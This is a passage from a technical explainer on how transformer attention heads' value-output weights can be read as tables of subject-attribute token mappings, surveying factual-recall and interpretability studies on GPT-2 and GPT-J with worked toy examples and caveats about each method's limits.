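# Reading subject-attribute mappings from attention-head weights, and how far the reading can be trusted

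## What does an attention head do when a model recalls a fact?

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-piece. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the text to another. A trained head consists of a few matrices. Anyone who has the model's weights can multiply these matrices together and look for structure in the result. In some heads, the structure resembles a list of facts, pairing product names with their makers or cities with their countries.

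Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", a model that has learned the fact continues with "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They split the fact into a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute (Apple), and treat everything in the query outside the subject as expressing the relation. Here, a model "recalls" a fact when it ranks the attribute first among all possible continuations. Geva and colleagues kept only the queries where this happened, so their account doesn't cover errors. They studied two openly available models, the largest version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers).

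### From the text to a probability for "Apple"

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 items in both models. Common words are usually single tokens, often with the preceding space attached. Rarer names are split into several tokens, so "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". The attribute can also be a fragment, such as "Wash" for "Washington". For simplicity, we treat the running query as five tokens, one per word, with "Music" at position 2 and "by" at position 5. In the formulas below, N is the last position.

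Each token then becomes a vector, a list of d numbers (d is 1,600 in this GPT-2). The embedding matrix E has one row per vocabulary entry, and the token's row is its starting vector. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer models typically leave position out of the embedding and encode it later, in the attention computation.

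From then on the vector at each position changes only by addition. Every layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result:

new x_i = old x_i + attention output at i + MLP output at i

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by one of its matrices, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output to the vector.

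An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only attention moves information between positions. Each position can use information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at position N by the unembedding matrix U, which has one column per vocabulary entry. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the probability of token t is exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u), where z_t is the logit of t. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so raising the logit of "Apple" by 1 while the others stay the same multiplies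 its odds against any other token by about 2.7. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) points out that GPT-2's unembedding matrix is the transpose of its embedding matrix. Other models learn a separate unembedding matrix.

These rules limit how "Apple" can become the top prediction. The prediction depends on the vector at "by", and the embedding of "by" contains no information about Beats Music. The vector at "Music" can combine information from both subject tokens, but it cannot depend on the relation, which comes later. So some attention layer has to carry information about the subject forward, either directly to "by" or through "is" and "owned".

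Geva and colleagues tested the direct route from the subject to the last position by preventing the last position from attending to the subject tokens across a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J). The probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60% when the window was in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens lowered it by 35–45%, and the sensitive layers were earlier. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information that had already spread to other positions in lower layers could still get through.

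### Where a head looks and what it writes

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each layer of this GPT-2 has 25. Each head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which form two pairs with different functions.

The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how much weight the head gives each position. Multiplying the vector at the last position by W_Q gives a query, and multiplying the vector at each position i by W_K gives a key. The score of a position is the dot product of the query with its key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A softmax over the positions then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1.

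The value and output matrices decide what the head writes. W_V squeezes the vector at an attended position down to a much shorter one (64 numbers in GPT-2), and W_O expands the result to full width again. Nothing non-linear happens between the two multiplications, so a single matrix W_VO = W_V W_O does the work of both. With this, the output of one head at the last position is

Σ_i A_Ni x_i W_VO, summed over i = 1, ..., N

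where

- N is the last position, here the token "by", and i runs over every position the head can attend to, including N itself;
- A_Ni is the attention weight, the share of its attention that the head at position N gives to position i;
- x_i is the vector at position i when it reaches this layer, a row of d numbers;
- W_VO is the head's value-output matrix, with d rows and d columns, the same for every position and every text.

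Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at "by" gives 0.7 of its attention to "Music", 0.1 to "Beats" and 0.2 to the other three tokens. Its output is 0.7 x_2 W_VO + 0.1 x_1 W_VO plus the terms for the other three tokens. The model adds this output and those of the other 24 heads to the vector at "by".

No practical software computes attention this way. Elhage and colleagues remark that multiplying by the full product would be horribly inefficient, and standard code stacks the results of all the heads before applying one large output matrix. Cutting that large matrix into one block per head gives the same numbers, however, so the treatment of heads as independent and additive is exact. (Readers who turn to the 2021 paper will find the order reversed, W_O W_V, because it writes vectors as columns. Many later papers say "OV circuit" for the same object.)

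When an attention head reads a subject's last token, the relation that follows the subject can change only how much of a fixed vector the head adds. For example, "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music was founded in" are identical up to "Music", so x_2 is the same in both at every layer, and so is x_2 W_VO for any given head. The relation can change only A_N2, the weight on that vector. The model can still give different answers, because different heads may attend to "Music" in the two cases and later layers can rework what the heads write.

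Elhage and colleagues found effects of the same constraint in small one-layer models. If a head raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", because what it writes when it attends to "keep" cannot depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". They call these cases bugs, but say the tradeoff probably helps the model overall.

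### Why the weights invite direct reading

With the attention weights fixed, the formula for a head contains only addition and multiplication by constants, so the head is linear in the vectors it reads. Doubling x_2 doubles its contribution, and if x_2 is a sum of several parts, the head's response to x_2 is the sum of its responses to the parts. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which one runs a model twice, recording the attention weights the first time and reusing them the second time. In a network with only attention layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. GPT-2's MLPs make the model as a whole nonlinear, but each head is still linear in its input with the attention weights fixed.

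One step needs more care. Before a head reads a vector z, the model normalises it:

LN(z) = ((z − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of z, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear operations, and adding β is a constant shift. Dividing by σ is not linear, because σ depends on z. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that if σ is held constant, the centring and scaling become a single matrix that can be multiplied into the head's weights beforehand, and β leaves a constant term. Models such as Llama 2 use a variant without the mean subtraction, which makes this slightly easier. Dar and colleagues leave out normalisation altogether, arguing that it changes a vector's magnitude but not its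 direction. This is true of dividing by σ, but γ and the mean subtraction can change the direction, so it is safer to fold them into the weights first.

Linearity matters here because x_2 is itself a sum. It consists of the embedding of "Music" (plus a position vector in GPT-2) and everything that earlier layers have added at that position. Up to the normalising scale, the head's response splits in the same way:

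x_2 W_VO = (embedding of "Music") W_VO + (everything added since) W_VO

We can compute the first term without running the model on any text. An MLP's output can't be split this way, because its response to a sum is generally not the sum of its responses to the parts. Dar and colleagues build on this property of attention. They stress that W_VO doesn't depend on the input, and they try to interpret all of a transformer's weights without running it on text. The usual alternative is to run the model on many examples and study the resulting activity, which takes more computation and doesn't guarantee that the findings extend to other inputs. A static reading is a description of a head based only on its weights and the token embeddings.

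A static reading is easy in an artificial setting. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a one-head model in which every token's vector is all zeros except for a single 1, and the head attends equally to all available positions. Each column of the value-output product then corresponds to one vocabulary item, and the matrix shows clear blocks for subjects and attributes. In a real model such as GPT-2, one could rotate all the vectors in the residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches them to match, and get identical behaviour from different numbers. An individual entry of W_VO therefore means nothing by itself, and a static reading needs some way to relate the matrix to words.

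### Turning a vector into a list of tokens

The unembedding matrix U can be used to interpret any vector of length d in the network as a list of tokens. Multiplying the vector by U, as if it were the final vector, gives each token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are listed. This is called projection to the vocabulary, or the "logit lens" when the vector comes from the residual stream at an intermediate layer. It works on weights as well as activations. For the subject Beats Music, Geva and colleagues projected an MLP weight vector from layer 20 of GPT-2 that contributes strongly to the subject's representation. The top tokens included "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "cloud".

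How informative such a list is depends on the vector. The list is well justified for a head's output at the last position. The final vector at that position is the sum of the starting embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLPs there, so, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, the logits are a sum with one term per component. The product of a head's output with the "Apple" column of U is that head's direct contribution to the logit of "Apple", and it is exact after accounting for the final normalisation. It excludes the head's indirect effects through later layers that use its output.

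The projection is closer to an educated guess for a vector in the middle of the network, or at another position, because it assumes that intermediate layers represent things in the same directions as the output does. Zhang and colleagues name this assumption as the method's main limitation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It attributes hard-to-read results elsewhere to representational drift, where the same feature may take a different form from one layer to the next. One remedy is to pass the vector through the heads' own weights before decoding it. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) does this for models that process images, multiplying an internal vector first by a matrix derived from attention heads and then by the unembedding.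 According to the paper, the first multiplication focuses the logit lens on the right subspace.

For the running query, the same two multiplications give A_N2 x_2 W_VO U, the amount that a head adds to every token's logit by attending to "Music". If "Apple" gets the largest increase, the head is helping to supply the fact, at least on this query. This computation requires running the model to get x_2. A static reading uses the embedding of "Music" instead, and repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives a complete table of token pairs for the head without any text. The substitution is a strong assumption, because earlier layers have added a good deal of information about Beats Music at position 2 by the time an upper layer reads it. Can one learn which facts a head supplies by looking only at W_VO, with the embeddings and unembeddings serving only as a dictionary?

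## How is a value-output matrix turned into a table of token pairs?

To read a value-output matrix in words, one multiplies it by the embedding matrix E on the input side and by the unembedding matrix U on the output side. The product is the token table:

M = E W_VO U

The entry in row s and column t, M(s, t), is the amount the head would add to the logit of token t if it gave all of its attention to token s and read only the raw embedding of s there. Elhage and colleagues derived this product, which they call the expanded OV matrix, for models with a single attention layer and no MLPs, where a head does read raw embeddings.

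### Why there is no need to store the whole table

Let n be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d_head the width of the short vector inside the head. The shapes are then:

- E has n rows and d columns;
- W_V has d rows and d_head columns, and W_O has d_head rows and d columns, so W_VO is d by d;
- U has d rows and n columns.

M is therefore n by n. Elhage and colleagues point out that with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, M has about 2.5 billion entries for one head.

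These entries hold far less information than a table of that size could. In the largest GPT-2, where d is 1,600 and d_head is 64, one head's W_V and W_O contain about 205,000 numbers in total. M has rank at most 64, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same 64 or fewer rows. Training therefore can't change one entry alone. Adjusting the head to strengthen the entry for iPod and Apple will also change the rows of tokens whose embeddings resemble that of iPod.

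The low rank also makes the table cheap to use. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such products in factored form, split at the narrowest point:

M = (E W_V)(W_O U)

The left factor is n by 64 and the right factor is 64 by n, about 6.4 million numbers together. One token's row of the table is that token's row of the left factor multiplied by the right factor. This takes about 3.2 million multiplications, which a laptop does almost instantly. Stored in full at four bytes per entry, the table would take up 10 gigabytes, and the tables for all 1,200 heads of this GPT-2 would take up 12 terabytes. To find the largest entries in the whole table, a program can compute the rows in batches, keeping only the token pairs with the largest entries so far.

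Folding the normalisation into the weights still leaves the division by σ, which scales each row by a single positive number. This preserves the order of the tokens within a row but can change which of two rows has the larger entries. For the first attention layer, Elhage and colleagues avoid the problem by normalising every embedding in advance.

### A toy head

A head with d = 4 and d_head = 2 is small enough to work out by hand. Take two product names and two makers:

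- the embedding of iPod is (1, 0, 0, 0) and that of Walkman is (0, 1, 0, 0);
- the unembedding of Apple is (0, 0, 1, 0) and that of Sony is (0, 0, 0, 1).

The four rows of W_VO are (0, 0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0.5), (0, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3). The head maps axis 1 to twice axis 3, axis 2 to half of axis 4, and axes 3 and 4 to three times themselves. Its output lies along axes 3 and 4, so the rank is 2, as expected for a head of this width.

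Multiplying the embedding of iPod by W_VO picks out the first row, (0, 0, 2, 0). The dot product of that vector with Apple's unembedding is 2, and with Sony's it is 0. The same steps for Walkman complete the table:

| Token read | Apple | Sony |
|---|---|---|
| iPod | 2 | 0 |
| Walkman | 0 | 0.5 |

The two 3s in the matrix don't affect the table, because neither embedding has a component along axis 3 or axis 4. They affect the head's output once earlier layers have added components along those axes.

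### Ways of reading the table

The most direct way is to sort one row. The row for iPod shows which tokens the head promotes when it attends to that token, and pairing iPod with the highest-scoring ones gives the token mappings. Since the softmax depends only on differences between logits, an entry matters only relative to the rest of its row. If every entry in the iPod row were 2, the head would have no effect on the prediction. Each row corresponds to a single token, so "Music" has a row but "Beats Music", which is more than one token, does not.

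Sorting a column shows which tokens trigger a given output. In the toy head, the Apple column has iPod at the top and Walkman at zero. Columns are a useful check on rows, because a head that promotes "Apple" after iPod may promote it after almost any token. If the entry for Walkman and Apple were 1.9, the iPod row would not change, but the head would hardly distinguish the two products.

To make this check systematic, one can pick a set of subjects and their correct attributes, compute only the block of entries for those rows and columns, and test whether each subject scores higher with its own attribute than with the others. The toy table is such a block, and its large entries are at the correct pairs. Using a block also reduces the temptation to search 2.5 billion entries for something that looks like a fact.

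Someone who doesn't yet know what a head does usually searches the whole table for the largest entries. Dar and colleagues did this for GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. They picked heads by hand and published the 50 highest pairs for each, which is one in every 50 million entries in a head's table. The pairs can also be less varied than they look, because the vocabulary contains several versions of many words. One list links "women", "Women" and "girls" to "Anne" and "Marie" in many combinations, which amounts to a single association between female words and female names.

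The lowest entries show what a head suppresses, which a list of the highest pairs leaves out. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied two heads in the smallest GPT-2 that raise the share of correct answers when the prompt has just stated a falsehood. They then gave the model prompts that stated the true fact and multiplied these heads' attention to the stated answer by 10. The model now repeated the fact in fewer than 70% of cases. They conclude that the heads suppress copying whether the text is true or false. Such a head would probably have strongly negative entries on the diagonal of the token table, where each token is paired with itself.

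The direction of a pair is easy to confuse. With row vectors, the row of M belongs to the token that the head reads. Dar and colleagues say that they transpose their tables before listing pairs so that the input comes first, but by their paper's own algebra, the untransposed table already has this order. Readers should recompute a printed pair before relying on it as a mapping from one token to the other.

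### How long vectors distort the top of the table

An entry of the table is a dot product, so it depends on lengths as well as directions:

M(s, t) = |e_s W_VO| × |u_t| × cos θ

Here e_s is the embedding of s, u_t is the unembedding of t, and θ is the angle between what the head writes and u_t. A token with a long unembedding vector gets large entries, positive or negative, in many rows. If Sony's unembedding in the toy model were ten times as long, the entry for Walkman and Sony would be 5, larger than the entry for iPod and Apple, even though the head's weights would be the same. A long embedding has a similar effect on its token's whole row.

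Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) report in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that in the smallest GPT-2, tokens the model is less likely to generate tend to have longer unembedding vectors. They regard these tokens as less interpretable. This probably helps to explain why published lists contain obscure tokens, such as the pair "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "ysc" in a list from Dar and colleagues. Dar and colleagues removed identical pairs from some lists, and in others kept only tokens that occur in a collection of film reviews. Such filters make a list easier to read, but they also make the head look tidier than it is.

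The lengths of embedding and unembedding vectors need different treatment. The model normalises a vector before the head reads it, so most of the advantage of a long embedding comes from omitting that step, which should be restored. The length of an unembedding vector does affect the size of the logit change in the model. Even so, a rare token may start from such a low score that a large increase leaves it far from the top. Yamagiwa and colleagues subtract the average unembedding vector and then divide each vector by its length. This is reasonable for finding a head's topic, but the resulting scores are no longer changes in logits. For a question about one subject, it is simpler to compare tokens within that subject's row and then check the columns of the highest-scoring ones.

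### What the table was first used for

Elhage and colleagues combined the token table with a similar table for attention, built from the query and key matrices. Together, the largest entries of the two tables give patterns of three tokens: the one the head attends to, the current one and the one the head promotes. One pattern is "Israel", "K" and "nes", which reflects the fact that Israel's parliament is the Knesset, so even a one-layer model can have a mapping that looks like knowledge. These heads used far more of their capacity for copying, in which an attended token raises its own score and, to a lesser extent, the scores of similar tokens.

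"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses the eigenvalues of M to identify copying heads with a single number, without anyone having to read the table. An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means, very roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own scores. A random matrix would have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with a manual inspection of the tables. The calculation is quick because AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so a 64 by 64 matrix can replace the 50,000 by 50,000 one.

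Elhage and colleagues don't treat positive eigenvalues as proof that a head copies. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues mean that the head copies on average. But a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some tokens when the head attends to them. What counts as copying is also vague. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

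A more basic limitation for factual mappings is that a head can pass the test for copying and also contain a list of products and makers. Suppose the toy model uses the same vector for a token's embedding and its unembedding, so that Apple's is (0, 0, 1, 0) and Sony's is (0, 0, 0, 1). The table is then a four-by-four matrix identical to W_VO. Apple promotes Apple and Sony promotes Sony, and the table's eigenvalues are 3, 3, 0 and 0, so the head counts as a copying head. Raising the entry for iPod and Apple from 2 to 200 leaves all four eigenvalues unchanged.

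The absence of a mapping is also weak evidence. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have a weight of zero only because another head attends to the same token and performs the same function.

### Rewriting the weights in terms of tokens

Dar and colleagues (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2023) derived the same table in a different way. They start by projecting a vector x from anywhere in the residual stream to the vocabulary, which gives the token scores x U. They reasoned that if these scores describe x well, we should be able to describe the head as an operation on scores.

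The derivation uses a right inverse of U, an n by d matrix U′ such that U U′ is the identity. One exists as long as the rows of U are independent, since the vocabulary is much larger than d. Inserting U U′ changes nothing, so

x W_VO U = x (U U′) W_VO U = (x U)(U′ W_VO U)

The left side of the identity is the head's effect on the logits for input x. The right side is the token scores of x multiplied by a token-by-token table, U′ W_VO U. The identity is exact for every x, including vectors that earlier layers have changed, so it covers more inputs than the derivation from raw embeddings.

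Exactness requires all 50,000 scores of x, but a human reader looks at only the top 50 or so. With the standard choice of inverse, the pseudo-inverse, a short list of top tokens represents the vector badly, so Dar and colleagues use the transpose of U instead. In GPT-2 the transpose of U is E, so the table is again E W_VO U.

Dar and colleagues tested this choice by measuring how well inner products between vectors are preserved when only the k largest token scores are kept. For random vectors in GPT-2 medium and k = 1,000, the agreement was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. The transpose was also generally better for k between 10 and 500, although the two did about equally well on vectors from the model's own residual stream. At higher values of k, the pseudo-inverse was better. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse gave erratic results but was ahead for most values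 of k. They still recommend the transpose there because it is more predictable. The transpose is therefore a practical compromise for short lists, but with it the equation above no longer holds exactly, and the table is no longer guaranteed to cover every x.

Dar and colleagues give several kinds of evidence that the tables are meaningful, the most vivid being their hand-picked lists of token pairs. One head in GPT-2 medium pairs fragments with surnames ("Hug" and "Hughes", "McC" and "McCain"). Another pairs the first letter of a word with its final piece, such as "G" and "vernment". A third pairs prepositions with nouns that go with them, such as "on" and "behalf". They also mention heads for geography and for various topics. Because they chose the heads themselves, we can't infer from the lists what share of heads is readable. Several lists contain the same pair in both orders, such as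 "senal" with "R" and "R" with "senal". A table of continuations would not need the reversed pair, so some of these entries may reflect a looser association.

The quantitative tests examine whether the vocabulary can serve as a common set of coordinates. W_VO is the sum of 64 matrices, each the product of a column of W_V and the matching row of W_O. After projection to the vocabulary, matching columns and rows shared far more top tokens than shuffled ones. In a run over 60 film reviews, the most active weight vectors in a layer covered the top tokens of that layer's actual output better than they covered the top tokens of a randomly chosen output.

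In another test, Dar and colleagues compared two BERT language models trained from different random starting points. Layers at the same depth matched when their weights were projected to the vocabulary, but the matching looked random without the projection. They also used the vocabulary to feed the internal vectors of one GPT-2 model into the last layers of another that they had trained to classify film reviews. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy, and the other eight did not do significantly better than guessing, which gives 50%.

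These results are good evidence that the vocabulary is not an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They provide little evidence about individual entries in a head's table, because none of the tests checks whether the head promotes the second token of a listed pair when it attends to the first in real text.

### When the transposed embedding can replace U

In a model with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, a program can use either E or U, and E W_VO Eᵀ is the correct table. In a model with untied embeddings, the logits come from U alone. Using Eᵀ instead gives the similarity between what the head writes and the tokens' input embeddings, not the head's contribution to the logits.

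For the toy head, a table computed with Eᵀ can pair iPod with the wrong company. If the unembeddings stay the same but Apple's embedding is (0, 0, 0, 1) and Sony's is (0, 0, 1, 0), the head still raises the logit of "Apple" by 2 when it reads iPod. The table, however, gives iPod a score of 2 with Sony and 0 with Apple. Real embeddings are unlikely to be swapped this exactly, but the embedding and unembedding matrices of an untied model don't have to agree.

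Elhage and colleagues similarly warn against treating the unembedding as the inverse of the embedding. The product E U gives the part of a token's effect on the next prediction that bypasses every layer. This product helps capture which words follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If the two matrices were inverses, each token would predict itself.

Using the model's own U on the output side is therefore safest in every case. The method also requires the model's last step to be linear. Dar and colleagues note that BERT, RoBERTa and T5 apply a small non-linear network before the final matrix, so for those models such a table doesn't give contributions to the logits.

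### Singular vectors

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black proposed another way to get words out of W_VO, using the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into simple parts ordered by strength. A head's matrix has at most d_head parts, each consisting of a direction l_k that the head reads, a direction r_k that it writes and a singular value σ_k that gives the strength of the connection. Multiplying the directions by the unembedding matrix gives a list of tokens for each, so a head yields up to 64 short lists instead of 50,000 rows.

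The toy head has two parts. The stronger one writes along axis 3, so "Apple" tops its list, and the other writes along axis 4, which puts "Sony" first. The lists correctly show that the head deals with these two companies, but they don't include "iPod" or "Walkman". The singular values are also misleading about the mappings. They are close together, at about 3.6 and 3.0, while the table entries are 2 and 0.5. The two 3s in the matrix contribute to the singular values whether or not any embedding uses them.

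To recover the mappings, one has to bring the embeddings back in:

M(s, t) = Σ_k σ_k (e_s · l_k)(r_k · u_t)

This is exactly the token table when all the parts are included, but only an approximation when just the strongest few are kept. The approximation may leave out something the head has learned. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares weight matrices of trained transformers with random ones and finds signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, so the weak parts of a head may not be noise.

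Campregher and colleagues applied the method to heads in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Their prompts state a falsehood and then ask for the same fact, for example by claiming that the official language of Australia is Indonesian. For each head, they measured whether its output favoured the false answer or the true one. Head 18 in layer 20 favours the truth, mainly when the answer is a place or a language, and its singular vectors list places and languages. The agreement is less good for head 7 in layer 21, which favours the truth when the answer is an organisation. Its lists are about food, clothing and hobbies. (This head has a much smaller effect than the other.)

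The words for a third head, head 5 in layer 24, are almost all geographical, but this head favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the true one when it is a language. A list of tokens shows a head's topic, but not which of those tokens the head will raise or lower on a given prompt. This is partly because reversing the signs of both l_k and r_k leaves the matrix unchanged, so the "top" and "bottom" of a list are interchangeable until one knows the head's input.

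The notation also makes it easy to confuse the directions a head reads with those it writes. The right-hand singular vectors are the directions it writes when W_V W_O acts on row vectors, but the directions it reads when W_O W_V acts on column vectors. Campregher and colleagues print the product in the second order and decode the right-hand vectors, so taken literally, their lists describe what the heads read. If their code multiplies in the other order, the lists describe what the heads write.

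A later paper, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, applies the method to MLP weights, as an alternative to training a separate model to interpret the transformer.

### Projection onto a head's subspace

Yamagiwa and colleagues discard the strengths. The output matrix of a head in the smallest GPT-2 can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. They mainly want to compare heads, and use the Projection Kernel to measure how much the subspaces of two heads overlap, and so whether a later head can read what an earlier one writes. To label the heads with words, they project every token's centred and normalised unembedding vector onto a head's subspace. A token's score is the length of its projection, which is 1 if the vector lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

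For the toy head's output matrix, the method finds the right tokens, Apple and Sony, but gives both a score of 1, even though the head promotes one four times as strongly as the other. It doesn't identify input tokens, and because the score is a length, which can't be negative, it can't distinguish promotion from suppression.

In the real model, the top tokens were fairly easy to interpret in the middle and late layers and harder in the early ones. One head in layer 10 had many political words, one in layer 9 had personal pronouns, and one in layer 8 had punctuation such as question marks. Yamagiwa and colleagues say it is not obvious whether the politics head makes political words more likely. To find out, they ran the model on a large collection of web text and added up the token probabilities implied by each head's output. They found no meaningful interpretation of the results, which they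 attributed to the many contexts unrelated to a head's top tokens.

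## Which subject-attribute mappings were found in factual recall?

A list of a head's strongest token pairs doesn't show whether the model uses them to answer questions. Geva and colleagues instead started with facts that a model recalled correctly, found the layers where attention supplied the answer, and then looked for each fact's subject and answer in the heads' token tables.

Their queries came from CounterFact, a dataset of facts with the last word missing, such as "Siemiatycze is located in the country of". They sampled queries that each model answers correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. They concluded from their experiments that recall has three steps. In the step they call subject enrichment, early layers add attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation moves to the last position of the query. Attention heads in the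 upper layers then extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector and write it at the last position.

### Enrichment and the transfer of the relation

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues collected the tokens in Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, leaving out common words and very short fragments, which gave about 1,150 candidate attributes per subject. They projected the vector at the subject's last token to the vocabulary after each layer and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were candidates. In the upper layers, the share was close to 50%, compared with about 2% for tokens picked at random. The average of the subject's raw token embeddings gives 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of these attributes cannot yet be read from the vector when it enters the network.

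For the subject "iPod Classic", the top tokens after layer 25 of GPT-2 are mostly generic product words, such as "Edition", "Series" and "Mini". After layer 35 they include "iPod", "Bluetooth" and "Apple". MLPs contribute most to this change. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token lowered the share of candidates at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. The relative contributions of MLPs and attention may differ in other model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention.

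Geva and colleagues inferred the order of the other two steps from the attention-blocking experiments, in which information about the relation reached the last position before information about the subject did. In a follow-up, they let the last position attend to only one of the subject's tokens. The prediction was usually preserved when that token was the subject's last. Otherwise, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50–100%.

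The 60% drop from blocking the whole subject may come partly from blocking the first token of the text. Many queries begin with the subject, and in these models, blocking attention to the first token does damage no matter what the token is. In another follow-up, Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, and the drop was at most 40%.

### How often attention supplies the answer

Geva and colleagues projected the output of every attention layer at the last position to the vocabulary. They called a layer an extraction event if the top token in this projection matched the model's final prediction. They ran the same check on the MLP layers.

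| | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with extraction by at least one attention layer | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Average number of extracting attention layers per query | 2.15 | 1.9 |
| Queries with extraction by at least one MLP layer | 31.3% | 41% |
| Queries with extraction by attention when the last position can't attend to the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |

Attention is therefore the more common route. The averages in the second row include queries without any extraction, so GPT-2 had about 2,600 events in total and GPT-J about 2,300. The last row suggests that most extraction depends on reading the subject directly. Some of the remainder may come from subject information that had already spread to other positions.

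The attention layer does more than copy the most prominent associations in the subject's vector. At each extraction event, the attribute ranks first in the layer's output. Geva and colleagues looked up its rank in the projection of the subject's vector at the same events, and the average was 999.5. That is in the top 2% of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but hundreds of other tokens typically score higher. A few very poor ranks could have raised the average a lot.

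An extraction event is a fairly rough measure. It shows which token ranks highest in a layer's output, but not how much that output changes the final prediction. A layer can also raise the answer's logit substantially without producing an event, if it raises another token's logit more.

### Looking up the answer in the token tables

An extraction event belongs to a whole attention layer. To find out whether individual heads have the relevant association in their weights, Geva and colleagues used the method of Dar and colleagues. For every extraction event, they checked whether the attribute was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in a head's table row for any of the subject's tokens. For the iPod Classic, for instance, "Apple" has to be in the top ten of the "iPod" row or the "Classic" row.

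They found such a head for 30.2% of the events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. (The 30.2% in the table above measures something else, and the match is a coincidence.) In GPT-2 the mappings were spread over 150 of the 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, which is roughly where information from the subject reaches the last position.

Geva and colleagues note that the table gives only "an approximation of the head's operation, which is applied to contextualized subject representations", meaning vectors to which earlier layers have already added information.

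The printed formula, Eᵀ W_VO E, doesn't work with the paper's definition of E, which has one row per vocabulary item and d columns. Eᵀ then has about 50,000 columns and W_VO has only d rows, so the two can't be multiplied. To repeat the analysis, one has to read the formula as E W_VO Eᵀ. The mismatch probably arose because Dar and colleagues write the same formula but define E with d rows, which makes it correct. GPT-J also has a separate unembedding matrix. If the analysis used the embedding matrix on both sides there too, the 39.3% is based on similarity to input embeddings and not on contributions to the logits.

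The paper prints three examples from GPT-2, leaving out repeated forms of the same word:

| Head (layer, number) | Subject | Token with the match | Top tokens in its row |
|---|---|---|---|
| (37, 3) | iPod Classic | iPod | Macintosh, iPod, Mac, Perse, **Apple**, MacBook, Beck, Philipp |
| (33, 13) | Barry Zito | ito | Baseball, MLB, infield, Bethesda, RPGs, pitching, outfield, Iw, **pitcher** |
| (44, 16) | Philippus van Limborch | van | Dutch, Netherlands, van, **Amsterdam**, Holland, Vanessa |

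The iPod row most clearly resembles a fact, because several of its top tokens relate to the company that makes the iPod. Even this row includes "Perse", "Beck" and "Philipp", which have no obvious connection to the iPod.

### Facts about a person or associations with part of a name?

The other two examples are harder to interpret as facts about the subject. Barry Zito was a baseball pitcher, and he may be one reason the model associates "ito" with baseball. But the row belongs to the token, so the head would promote "pitcher" for anyone whose name contains "ito", as long as the head read the raw embedding.

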